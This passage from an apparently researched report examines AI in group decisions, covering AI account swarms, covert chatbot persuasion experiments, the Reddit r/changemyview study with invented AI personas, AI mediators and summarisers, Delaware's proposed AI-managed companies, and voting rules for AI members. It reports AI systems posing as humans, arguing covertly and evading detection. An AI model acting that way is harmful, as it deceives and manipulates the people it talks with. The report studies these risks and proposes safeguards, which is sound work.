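False accounts also have limited influence if few people see their posts or pay attention to them. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed group that ran false accounts, tried to influence Americans on Twitter. But 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the agency depended on human staff, whom AI could replace at much lower cost. Cheaper accounts would not by themselves reach the other 99% of users, though, who may never see the posts or may scroll past them.

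Small online groups are probably easier targets than national electorates. If thirty people usually post in a DAO's forum, an operator needs only thirty-one false accounts to outnumber them, and every member who reads the forum will see the false majority. Proof of personhood would stop most of these accounts, but many forums require only an email address.

### Whether people can recognise AI participants

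People are bad at recognising AI members of a text discussion. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. It used the same design as the earlier experiment on contrarian and supportive AI teammates, and apparently much of the same data. The 786 people who judged whether their teammates were AI did no better than chance, even if they knew a lot about AI.

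Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, repeated themselves or disagreed, but these traits had little to do with whether a teammate was an AI. Software that analysed the wording and timing of messages could tell AI participants from humans very accurately. A platform may therefore be able to detect AI participants that its members can't. The AI agents in this experiment weren't trying to fool such software, though, and a swarm's operator could test messages against a detector before posting them.

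Asking members to ignore anyone who seems artificial would do more harm than good. Participants labelled 28% of their human teammates as AI, and only 32% of their AI teammates. At those rates, a typical member of a forum with 90 people and 10 AI accounts would ignore about 25 of the people and three of the AI accounts.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers from the University of Zurich ran the best-known test of undisclosed AI persuasion on a public forum without the users' consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to commenters who change their mind. The comments came from accounts that appeared to be human, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a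 trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

The researchers' draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. This suggests that AI can persuade people who aren't paid to listen, but the comparison overstates how persuasive AI is, because many ordinary comments are brief or careless and people who post on this forum have asked others to change their minds. The experiment also tested individual comments rather than a fabricated majority.

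The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and asked the university to block publication. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people who hadn't agreed to take part. The researchers answered that telling users would have ruined the test, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the public needed to know what malicious actors could do. The university's ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

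The moderators had the stronger case, at least about the invented identities. A user who changes their mind because of an invented rape survivor's account has relied on false evidence. The researchers could have learned much of what they wanted by testing comments without false life stories, or by recruiting forum users who had agreed in advance to encounter undisclosed AI at some point.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

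The most realistic test so far ran during the 2026 US midterm campaign. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and ran an experiment with 3,160 people. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other users had a normal chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

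The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert arguments shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be zero, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21 points. One reason for the difference is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. But users whose conversations offered more openings for the argument weren't persuaded more, so brief mentions probably have little effect even when they are frequent.

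Part of the tenfold difference comes from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the covert effect up to eight weeks after a mention. If the open conversation's effect had shrunk to 40% of its initial size within a month, as in the 2025 UK experiments, it would have been about 0.14, or four times the covert effect.

Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the chatbot's operator, because users who received it were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more users, but more users would also notice the attempt.

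Few people seem to have asked chatbots about the midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the election. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

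Suppose 8% of voters each had one conversation with a chatbot that favoured the same candidate, and the conversation moved their votes by 3 points, about as much as such conversations moved candidate preferences in 2024. The national vote would shift by roughly 0.24 points (0.08 × 3), and only about a third of that shift would remain a month later. A covert campaign has less effect on each person but could reach far more people. If half of all voters used one company's chatbot and it moved their votes by 1 point, the national vote would shift by half a point. Either shift would have been enough to reverse Florida's result in 2000, but very few elections are that close.

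Voters also hear from rival campaigns, friends and news organisations, as Vargiu and Nai point out, and can ignore any of them. In most of the experiments, people heard from one persuader and no opponent.

Foreign governments used AI around the midterms, but there is no public evidence that this changed votes. *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reported that Kremlin-backed groups had returned to tactics from earlier elections. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that Russia, China and Iran were using AI to plan propaganda campaigns abroad, though in mid-October it wasn't clear whether they were using those methods against the midterms.

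On 20 October, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. An AI committee member that searches the web could make the same mistake and present a fabricated story to the whole group as background research.

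Committees and citizens' assemblies are in some ways closer to the experiments than to ordinary chatbot use. Their members have agreed to discuss one question, they can't easily avoid an AI participant that keeps raising it, and they often vote soon afterwards, before the effect can fade. The small effect of covert persuasion over eight weeks is therefore little reassurance for a group that has chosen to include an AI participant. Unlike most participants in the experiments, however, members of these groups also hear other members disagree.

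## AI systems that summarise debate and draft the group's statement

An AI system that writes the statement a group endorses, or the summary officials read, can affect the group's decision without arguing for a position. In experiments, people have liked AI-written statements, and their views have moved closer together after reading them. But drafting also involves deciding what to leave out, and members can endorse a text without noticing what is missing.

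### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five.

Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick the best ones to show the members. The rule passes Tideman's clone test, so near-identical drafts don't split the vote. Members rank these drafts and privately criticise the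 winner. The system writes new drafts using the criticisms, and members rank those too. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

In 75 groups, a member paid to act as mediator wrote a statement to compete with the AI's, and members preferred the AI's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

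Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, and this gap grew by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can move it by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

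This gain in agreement may not depend on AI. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, but those groups had no discussion or shared statement. When groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, their members' views converged by a similar amount. People can also converge just by talking. In the charity experiment in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, the consensus score of groups without an AI facilitator rose from 51.8 to 80.7.

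The criticism round seems to have protected minorities. Members with the minority view made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, according to an analysis of the wording. Even so, members' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no reliable link between which way the machine's statements leaned and which way groups moved. This is some evidence against bias, but the test measured only how far a statement leaned towards one side, so it could miss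 bias in the choice of reasons a statement included. Every group used the same machine, so any such bias could have moved them all the same way.

### Writing several statements instead of one

A single statement may be the wrong goal when people disagree deeply. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it.

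Generative social choice produces a slate, which is a set of statements that can contradict each other. A language model can write statements that no participant suggested, and an algorithm selects a slate that represents groups in proportion to their size. In the original version, by Sara Fish and colleagues, five statements for 100 people would represent 20 people each. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) instead limits the total number of words, so larger groups can get longer statements.

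The algorithm prompts the model to write a statement that as many people as possible would rate highly, and then to predict each person's rating. Longer statements need more supporters. If the statement has enough for its length, the algorithm adds it to the slate, sets those supporters aside and continues with everyone else. When it finds no more statements with enough support, it lowers the rating that counts as support.

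With *n* people and a limit of *B* words, each person controls *B*/*n* words. If 80 people share 160 words, a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. The guarantee matches each person to one statement on the slate, with longer statements representing proportionally more people. It then rules out any group *S* and alternative statement *α*, of length *c*(*α*), for which all of the following hold at some rating *θ*:

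- |*S*| ≥ *c*(*α*) × *n*/*B*, rounded up
- everyone in *S* would rate *α* at *θ* or higher
- everyone in *S* would rate their own matched statement below *θ*

In the example, no group of 20 people could all rate some other 40-word statement 5 out of 6 while each rating their own below 5.

This assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the most popular statement. Boehmer and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for models that make mistakes. Let *β* be the largest error in a predicted rating. Let *γ* be the share of the best possible number of supporters that the model's statement is sure to get, *μ* the share of the allowed length that it searches effectively, and *δ* how far its supporters' ratings may fall short of the target. A group must then be 1/(*γμ*) times as large to have a guarantee, and its members' ratings of their own statements can be lower by 2*β* +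 *δ*.

Suppose *γ* and *μ* are both 0.8, predictions are off by at most one point, and *δ* is zero. The 40-word statement then needs 32 supporters instead of 20. If all 32 would rate it 6, the guarantee rules out that they would all rate their own statements below 4, but it still allows them to rate their own statements at 4. Nobody can promise that a real model will stay within these limits.

Boehmer and colleagues tested a version called PROSE, built on GPT-4o, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table compares it with giving GPT-4o all the comments and asking for a proportional slate. A violation is an alternative statement that breaks the guarantee, out of 100 sampled:

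| Comments | Average rating, PROSE | Average rating, single prompt | Violations, PROSE | Violations, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, balanced | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control, imbalanced | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

These ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, came from GPT-4o with different instructions, not from the people who wrote the comments. One reason for caution is that, on the obesity drug, a slate GPT-4o wrote without seeing any reviews averaged 3.15, higher than the one it wrote after reading them all. The higher scores for PROSE are promising, but they don't show that the reviewers would have felt better represented.

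### How a drafter influences a decision

A drafter has power whenever a group would accept more than one text because, as with agenda control, the drafter chooses what the others vote on. Suppose five members of a citizens' panel want to spend 40, 50, 50, 60 and 60 on a new road, and each will endorse any figure within 20 of their own. All five would endorse anything from 40 to 60, so a drafter who prefers 60 can write 60 and get unanimous support. Allowing amendments would fix this, because the panel would vote three to two to change 60 to 50.

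Wording can have the same effect without any numbers. The panel might unanimously endorse both "the road should go ahead once funds are available" and "the road should wait until funds are available". An official could easily read the first as support and the second as a reason for delay.

Merging objections can also change the outcome. If one resident objects that a proposed road would destroy a wood and another that it would cost too much, an AI system might summarise both objections as concern about the road's impact. The council could then promise to plant trees and appear to have answered both residents.

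The model that predicts members' rankings is a further source of influence in the Habermas Machine. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers these preferences instead of asking for them. Suppose three of five members prefer draft A to draft B, and the model predicts each member's preference correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The machine will favour B 35% of the time, and if it shows only its favourite, the members won't know that A existed. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

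### What AI summaries leave out

When a model summarises a long debate, a speaker's place in the order can matter as much as what the speaker said. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and software compared this with the original speech. The table gives the expected match, calculated from the study's regression results, where 0 means that nothing of the speech survived:

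| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, one step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, in stages | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't reduce the differences, but having them summarise in stages did. They first summarised each speech separately, then combined all the positions, issues, arguments and proposals, and finally wrote the whole summary. For the two stronger models in the table, part of the greater equality came from representing the first speaker less well.

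Summarising in stages left other biases in place. The Claude models included more of what left-of-centre parties had said, and so did Phi-4 once it summarised in stages. The models also represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, even when working from the Parliament's official English translations. Some of that loss may have come from the translations.

Summaries are also more likely to leave out unusual opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on public comments. For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, it collected 1,000 opinions per question and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries were less representative of the views of people who said yes, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. On the human raters' five-point scale,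 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point. The gap between randomly chosen groups of opinions was 0.001 to 0.002, so unequal group sizes don't explain the result.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The scores came from a trained model and had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's scores. Software that looked for unusual content also found a gap of 0.03 to 0.04, but the people it identified were mostly not those who considered themselves a minority. A person who feels isolated may hold a common view, and someone who connects tariffs with race relations may not realise how rare the argument is. A council that checks its summary only with groups it already knows to be minorities would miss people who don't realise their arguments are rare.

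### Scaling up to thousands of people

Scale is the strongest argument for AI drafters, because a person can't combine a thousand opinions in an afternoon. But in the 18-model study, the quality of summaries stopped improving after about 100 opinions. Tessler and colleagues (2026) also warn that a statement written to please a very large group may become bland, and that it is hard to check whether it includes opinions no participant expressed.

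One proposal is to divide 1,000 residents into tables of ten, write a statement for each table, and then combine the statements ten at a time. Residents could check the text at each level. However, a view held by one person at every table has 100 supporters and could still be lost if each table's statement leaves it out. Even if each of the three rounds keeps 80% of the points, only about half reach the final text.

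Another limit, identified in *Habermolt* (2026), is that people still have to read drafts, write replies and come back, so organisers may be tempted to let models stand in for them. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. Simulated members started with the real members' answers, but the simulated groups reached full agreement far more often than the real ones. In two follow-up analyses that measured people and models more similarly, the gap was 34 to 44 percentage points. Agreement in the simulated groups was also a poor indicator of whether they were right. People may behave differently when discussing policy, but a simulated criticism round could easily miss the objections that gave minorities more weight in the Habermas Machine.

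### Getting the losing side to accept a decision

Even a well-drafted statement leaves some people on the losing side. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to accept the result as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase losers' consent by showing people the experiences behind other people's views.

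The researchers randomly assigned 181 Americans to four groups. People in two of the groups first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Everyone voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. One of the interviewed groups and one of the other groups then explored a map that placed each participant according to the AI's prediction of their support, and could listen to recordings of people explaining their experiences. The researchers then told everyone that each decision had gone against them.

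The map raised people's trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and their understanding of how it was reached by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to comply was smaller, at 0.34, and could more easily be due to chance. People said they had learned a lot, but their support for the policies didn't measurably change. The AI interview raised people's sense of being heard by 0.51, but those who had it gained much less trust from the map, about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest the interview made people feel more invested, so losing bothered them more.

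The decisions were simulated. For people who saw the map, the researchers chose which participants to display so that average support matched the result they wanted to show. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. This was a reasonable way to study how people respond to losing, but it means the map increased trust in a result the researchers had chosen in advance. One participant suspected the percentages were fake, then decided the profiles were real after hearing their own recording. The recordings were real, but they couldn't show whether the selection was fair. An organiser could use the same method to win acceptance for a decision that most people opposed.

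### An AI drafter and a human secretary

Human chairs and secretaries have many of the same powers, including deciding which objections to record. They also get tired and may favour people they know. The two studies of summaries compared models with each other rather than with human note-takers, so they don't show that an AI would leave out more than a secretary does. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the AI did at least as well as amateur mediators and took seconds instead of minutes.

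The larger difference is that one AI model can draft for many groups. If 100 towns each have their own secretary, the secretaries' slants will mostly cancel out, but if one model writes all the summaries, they will share its slant, as with AI delegates that share a model. A national government that reads the summaries might mistake that slant for public opinion. Members also usually know their secretary and that person's interests, but they may know nothing about how a provider trained its model.

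However, an AI drafter is easier to test than a human secretary, who can't forget the meeting before writing the minutes again. A town can give the model the same comments in a different order, or remove one objection, and see how the summary changes.

A group can also divide the work between people and AI. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the AI's drafts before sharing them, which would help most if the facilitator had also read the original opinions. A group could also use AI before drafting starts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI prompted people to reflect on a policy before they discussed it in groups of three. If they asked it for facts, it encouraged them to search for themselves. An AI used this way can still influence people through its questions, but it doesn't write the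 record of what they think.

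## Legal and procedural limits on AI seats and votes

An AI system can draft, advise and argue for almost any group, because none of these requires legal status. The law often restricts who can vote as a member, but those restrictions don't limit how closely a human member follows AI advice. A group that wants more protection against AI influence therefore has to build it into its own procedures.

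### Who may vote and who may be a director

Ordinary citizenship and age rules keep AI systems out of public elections. Voters in US federal elections, for example, must be citizens aged 18 or over. Local rules have occasionally been looser, and some Delaware towns have let companies that own property vote. In a referendum in the city of Newark, one property manager cast 31 votes, each on behalf of a different company. The city later changed its rules, but a company run by an AI system could in principle have voted under the old ones.

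At least three US states have passed laws against treating AI systems as legal persons: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also deny personhood to animals and to natural features such as rivers. A 2025 Ohio bill also proposed barring AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers. Denying personhood should stop an AI system from owning property or suing in its own name, but a company can still do whatever its AI system recommends.

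Among US states, Delaware's company law matters most because more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered there, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires every director to be "a natural person", that is, a human. California and Nevada have the same requirement, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. A corporation registered in any of these states therefore couldn't elect an AI director the way Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund did.

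British law is less strict. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, a company needs at least one human director, but the others can be any legal person, including another company. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be a director itself. In 2015 Parliament added section 156A to the *Companies Act 2006*, which would require every director to be human, but by early 2025 the government had not brought it into force.

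### Delaware's proposed AI companies

Quinn reports that an AI agent called Luna already runs a shop in San Francisco, where it chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Delaware is considering giving such agents a legal role. In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution to develop a testing programme, according to Delaware News (2025), and a draft bill followed in June 2026. Nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature as of 19 November, but Spotlight Delaware reports that this is likely to happen in 2027.

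The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC would have a single owner, called its member, an AI agent as its manager, and no board. During the trial, only a Delaware business could set one up, with approval from a committee of ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice. Each test could last up to two years.

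One AI agent makes all of an AIC's decisions, so the company has no internal group vote to distort, but it could vote in other groups. The draft lets an AIC pursue any lawful purpose except banking, so it could presumably own shares or DAO tokens and vote them. It might also become a director of a British company, which would in effect give its AI agent a vote on that board. However, the trial is limited to Delaware's market unless the committee reaches agreements with regulators elsewhere.

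Much of the debate about the bill concerns who pays if an AI agent causes harm. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, argued in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct traceable and give injured people a company to sue. Both have a stake in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme, and Nay founded the firm building it, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*.

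The member would generally not be liable for the AIC's debts if the AIC had enough capital, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking, or business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers this protection too generous. Jenkins (2026) reports that Ann Lipton, who writes for a business law blog, questions whether it would protect owners at all.

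The draft bill's text gives some support to Lipton's doubt. It requires the member to keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities, and creditors can enforce that duty. If an AIC with $1 million in assets caused $5 million of damage, the member would, on a literal reading, have to add more than $4 million. But another section says the AIC's debts are not the member's. The legislature would need to resolve this conflict before anyone could know how well the bill protects owners.

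On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, announced an investigation into the plan's potential harms and lack of transparency, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Comer wrote to Meyer asking for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to a federal law restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

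### Three voting rules on a nine-member board

A club, a DAO or a foreign fund may still be free to give AI systems votes, and its voting rule then determines how much those votes matter. Suppose a board has six people and three AI members that run on one model and always vote alike. Under simple majority, a motion needs five of the nine votes. Under a rule of one vote per model, the three AI members share a single vote, so a motion needs four of seven. Under a double majority, it needs more than half of the people and more than half of the AI members. The table shows what happens when the people split four to two:

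| People for and against | AI members | Simple majority | One vote per model | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–2 | For | Passes 7–2 | Passes 5–2 | Passes |
| 4–2 | Against | Fails 4–5 | Passes 4–3 | Fails |
| 2–4 | For | Passes 5–4 | Fails 3–4 | Fails |
| 2–4 | Against | Fails 2–7 | Fails 2–5 | Fails |

In every row, the AI members get their way under simple majority, and the human majority gets its way under one vote per model. The double majority stops the AI members from passing a motion that most of the people oppose, but still lets them block one that most of the people support.

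If the board's questions have right answers, following the human majority isn't always best. Suppose that each person is right 60% of the time, that errors are independent apart from those the AI members share, and that half of all motions deserve to pass. The board is then right this often:

| AI members are right | Simple majority | One vote per model | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 81% | 77% | 70% |
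| 50% of the time | 60% | 68% | 59% |

One vote per model lowers the board's accuracy by four points if the AI is good and raises it by eight if the AI is no better than a coin toss. It is therefore the safer choice for a board that doesn't know how good its AI members are. The double majority has the lowest overall accuracy because it favours the status quo. With the better AI, it rejects 96% of the bad motions but passes only 44% of the good ones. That could suit a board that makes irreversible decisions, such as selling a company, but not one that has to approve a budget every year.

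### Counting one model once

The rule of one vote per model addresses the extra power that copies gain by voting alike. The hardest part is deciding what counts as one model, and a city would have the same problem defining a lineage of AI voters. Copies with different instructions may disagree often enough to deserve separate votes, and models from competing companies may make many of the same mistakes.

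Online groups may not know which models are voting. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, note that the model underlying an AI agent on a blockchain may be opaque. They found that only two of 13 technical standards written for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain had reached final form. Hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies which program it ran, is a partial remedy. It could confirm that an AI delegate uses the stated model, but not that two models with different names are meaningfully different.

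The rule also works badly for AI delegates. If 60 members of an association each instruct a delegate and all the delegates run on one model, counting them once would take away 59 people's votes. The rule makes more sense for AI members with their own seats, which don't represent anyone in particular.

### Capping the total weight of AI votes

A cap limits the combined share of AI votes, so it works even if different models agree or nobody can tell them apart. To see how much protection it gives, let *c* be the share of all votes that AI members cast. They then have c/(1 − c) votes for every human vote. If they all vote alike, they can overturn any human majority whose lead, as a share of the human votes, is smaller than that:

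| AI share of all votes | Human majorities that AI votes can overturn |
|---|---|
| 5% | Up to about 52.6% |
| 10% | Up to about 55.6% |
| 20% | Up to 62.5% |
| One third | Up to 75% |

On the nine-member board, a 20% cap would give each AI member half a vote. Four people could then outvote the other two and all three AI members, by 4 votes to 3.5. The same cap would be much too loose in a large electorate, where people often split more evenly than 62 to 38 and the AI votes could then decide the result.

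Companies have used similar caps on shareholders. For decades, German law capped any Volkswagen shareholder at 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned. A cap like this works only if the company can tell who controls each vote. AI votes are easier to disguise than large shareholdings because a person can submit an AI system's ballot as their own.

A cap can also distort decisions when AIs vote as delegates for people. Suppose 400 of an association's 1,000 members vote through AI delegates and the association caps AI votes at 20% of the total. The 400 delegates would share 150 votes against the other members' 600, so each person with a delegate would have 0.375 of a vote. If those people are mostly members with little time to attend meetings, the cap reduces the influence of people whom delegates could help.

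### Separate tallies

Requiring both a human and an AI majority is an odd choice for a group worried about AI influence, because it gives the AI members a veto. Under a simple majority, the three AI members can't stop a motion that five or six people support, but under a double majority they can stop one that all six support.

Swiss cantons hold such a veto, because changes to the constitution need a majority of both voters and cantons. In 2020 an initiative on companies' responsibility for abuses abroad won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. The Swiss accept this because they want to protect small cantons. There is no similar reason to protect AI members unless they have interests of their own.

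A better version for most groups would require a majority of all votes and a majority of the people, but not a majority of the AI members. The AI members could then block a motion that four of the six people support, but not one that five support. A group can also keep its existing rule and publish separate counts of the human and AI votes. This takes very little effort and shows how often the AI votes changed the result, although it doesn't show whom the AI members persuaded.

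### An advisory voice without a vote

AI members without votes can't outvote anyone, and the group can still use what they know. Groups already do this with people. For example, four legislators would sit on Delaware's AIC committee without votes. But removing an AI member's vote doesn't reduce its influence over the discussion, and a board whose members copy the AI's advice a third of the time is about as accurate as one that gives the AI three of nine seats.

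Researchers have compared advisory and voting roles for AI more directly than they have tested most of these rules. Berger and colleagues found that decisions were more accurate on average when the AI voted than when it advised, but less accurate when the AI was wrong. An advisory role is therefore a sensible default for a new AI member. A group that can check the AI's advice against known answers could later decide whether to give it a vote.

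### Voting before the AI speaks

A group can also record its human members' votes before they hear from the AI. This protects their independent judgement from an early, confident recommendation and shows how they would have voted without it. If the first vote is final, members vote without information that might have changed their minds, but letting them revise it weakens the protection.

People revise even correct answers, as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants often did when all three advisers were wrong. A first ballot alone will therefore not stop people from following bad advice, but it makes any change of vote visible. If a board votes four to two in favour, then four to two against after hearing from an AI member, the chair can ask the two people who switched what convinced them.

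That question is useful only if they can answer honestly. A director who has voted in public may defend that vote to avoid looking weak, even if the AI found a real mistake in the proposal. A secret first ballot reduces this pressure, though the chair would then know that two people had switched but not who. For important decisions, the group could hold the final vote a week later to give members time to check the AI's claims.

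### A human power to reopen decisions

Some errors are discovered only after the vote. Suppose any three people on the nine-member board can reopen a decision within two weeks, and only people vote the second time. If a motion passes five to four with the votes of three AI members and two people, the other four people can reopen it and defeat it four to two. If they always use this power, the AI votes have no effect whenever most of the people disagree with them.

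Reopening would also reverse some good decisions. If the AI is right 80% of the time and each person 60%, the AI is right in 64% of the cases where it disagrees with a four-to-two human majority, so the people would do better to let the result stand in those cases. They may also fail to reopen decisions when they should, since the students in Hu's bridge experiment didn't reliably become more confident after being right or less confident after being wrong.

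The power also makes every decision provisional for two weeks, which complicates commitments such as buying a building. It can't recover money already paid to someone who won't return it, so some DAOs delay approved transactions before software carries them out. The Delaware draft gives members less control over completed actions. A member could change the AI agent or dissolve the AIC, and the agent would have to document every action, but the draft does not expressly let the member undo a contract the agent has signed.

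### What disclosure reveals

Disclosing an AI member's model, instructions and operator can reveal concentrated influence that the other members otherwise couldn't see. If a company's directors know that the chief executive's staff write an AI director's instructions, they can discount its support for the chief executive. Members can also treat agreement between two AI members as weaker evidence if they know the two share a model. All three items matter because two operators can give the same model opposite instructions, and one operator can change the instructions overnight.

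The Delaware General Assembly draft would require an AIC to disclose its operator publicly, but not its model. An AIC's public certificate must name its member and state that an AI agent manages the business, and it can't include anything about the agent's design. A separate operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the draft doesn't require the AIC to publish it. Before dealing with another business, the AIC must disclose who its member is and where to complain, but not which model it uses. Records that regulators collect would be exempt from the state's public records law. Many AICs could therefore run on the same model without their customers knowing, although regulators could find out by inspecting records.

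Publishing an AI member's full instructions helps outsiders write proposals that exploit them, as Hall did with an imitation proxy adviser. If the AI is a personal delegate, its instructions may also reveal its owner's political views. A group could limit these harms by naming the model and operator publicly but showing the full instructions only to members or an independent auditor.

### People who follow AI advice privately

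None of the limits on AI votes applies to a person who asks a chatbot at home and votes as it recommends. Suppose a board has nine human members and bans AI seats. Six of them decide for themselves and support a motion by four to two. The other three ask the same model and follow its advice to vote against the motion, which fails by five to four, as it did when the model had three seats. There would be no AI votes to cap or to merge under a rule of one vote per model, and the human tally would show a majority against the motion. A first ballot wouldn't help either if the three had asked the model before the meeting.

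A strict cap on AI seats could make indirect influence through human directors more common. A company that can't give its preferred model a seat can still supply it to every director as an assistant, and its influence is then harder to measure. Indirect influence is probably already the more important kind in Delaware, where directors must be human but can consult a model about every agenda item.

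Disclosure can help if members are willing to cooperate. Before the final vote, the board could ask each member whether they consulted a model, which one, and what it recommended. If three members name the same model, the chair can put the question to a different model or to a human expert. The other members can also read the advice and look for mistakes. Even a short open discussion might expose a false cost estimate that three members had received privately.

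But a declaration can't show how much the advice mattered. A director who checked the model's answer against the accounts would make the same declaration as one who copied it. Directors may also not know that AI influenced them, for instance if a model wrote the staff memo they relied on. And the board has no practical way to check what a director typed into their own phone.

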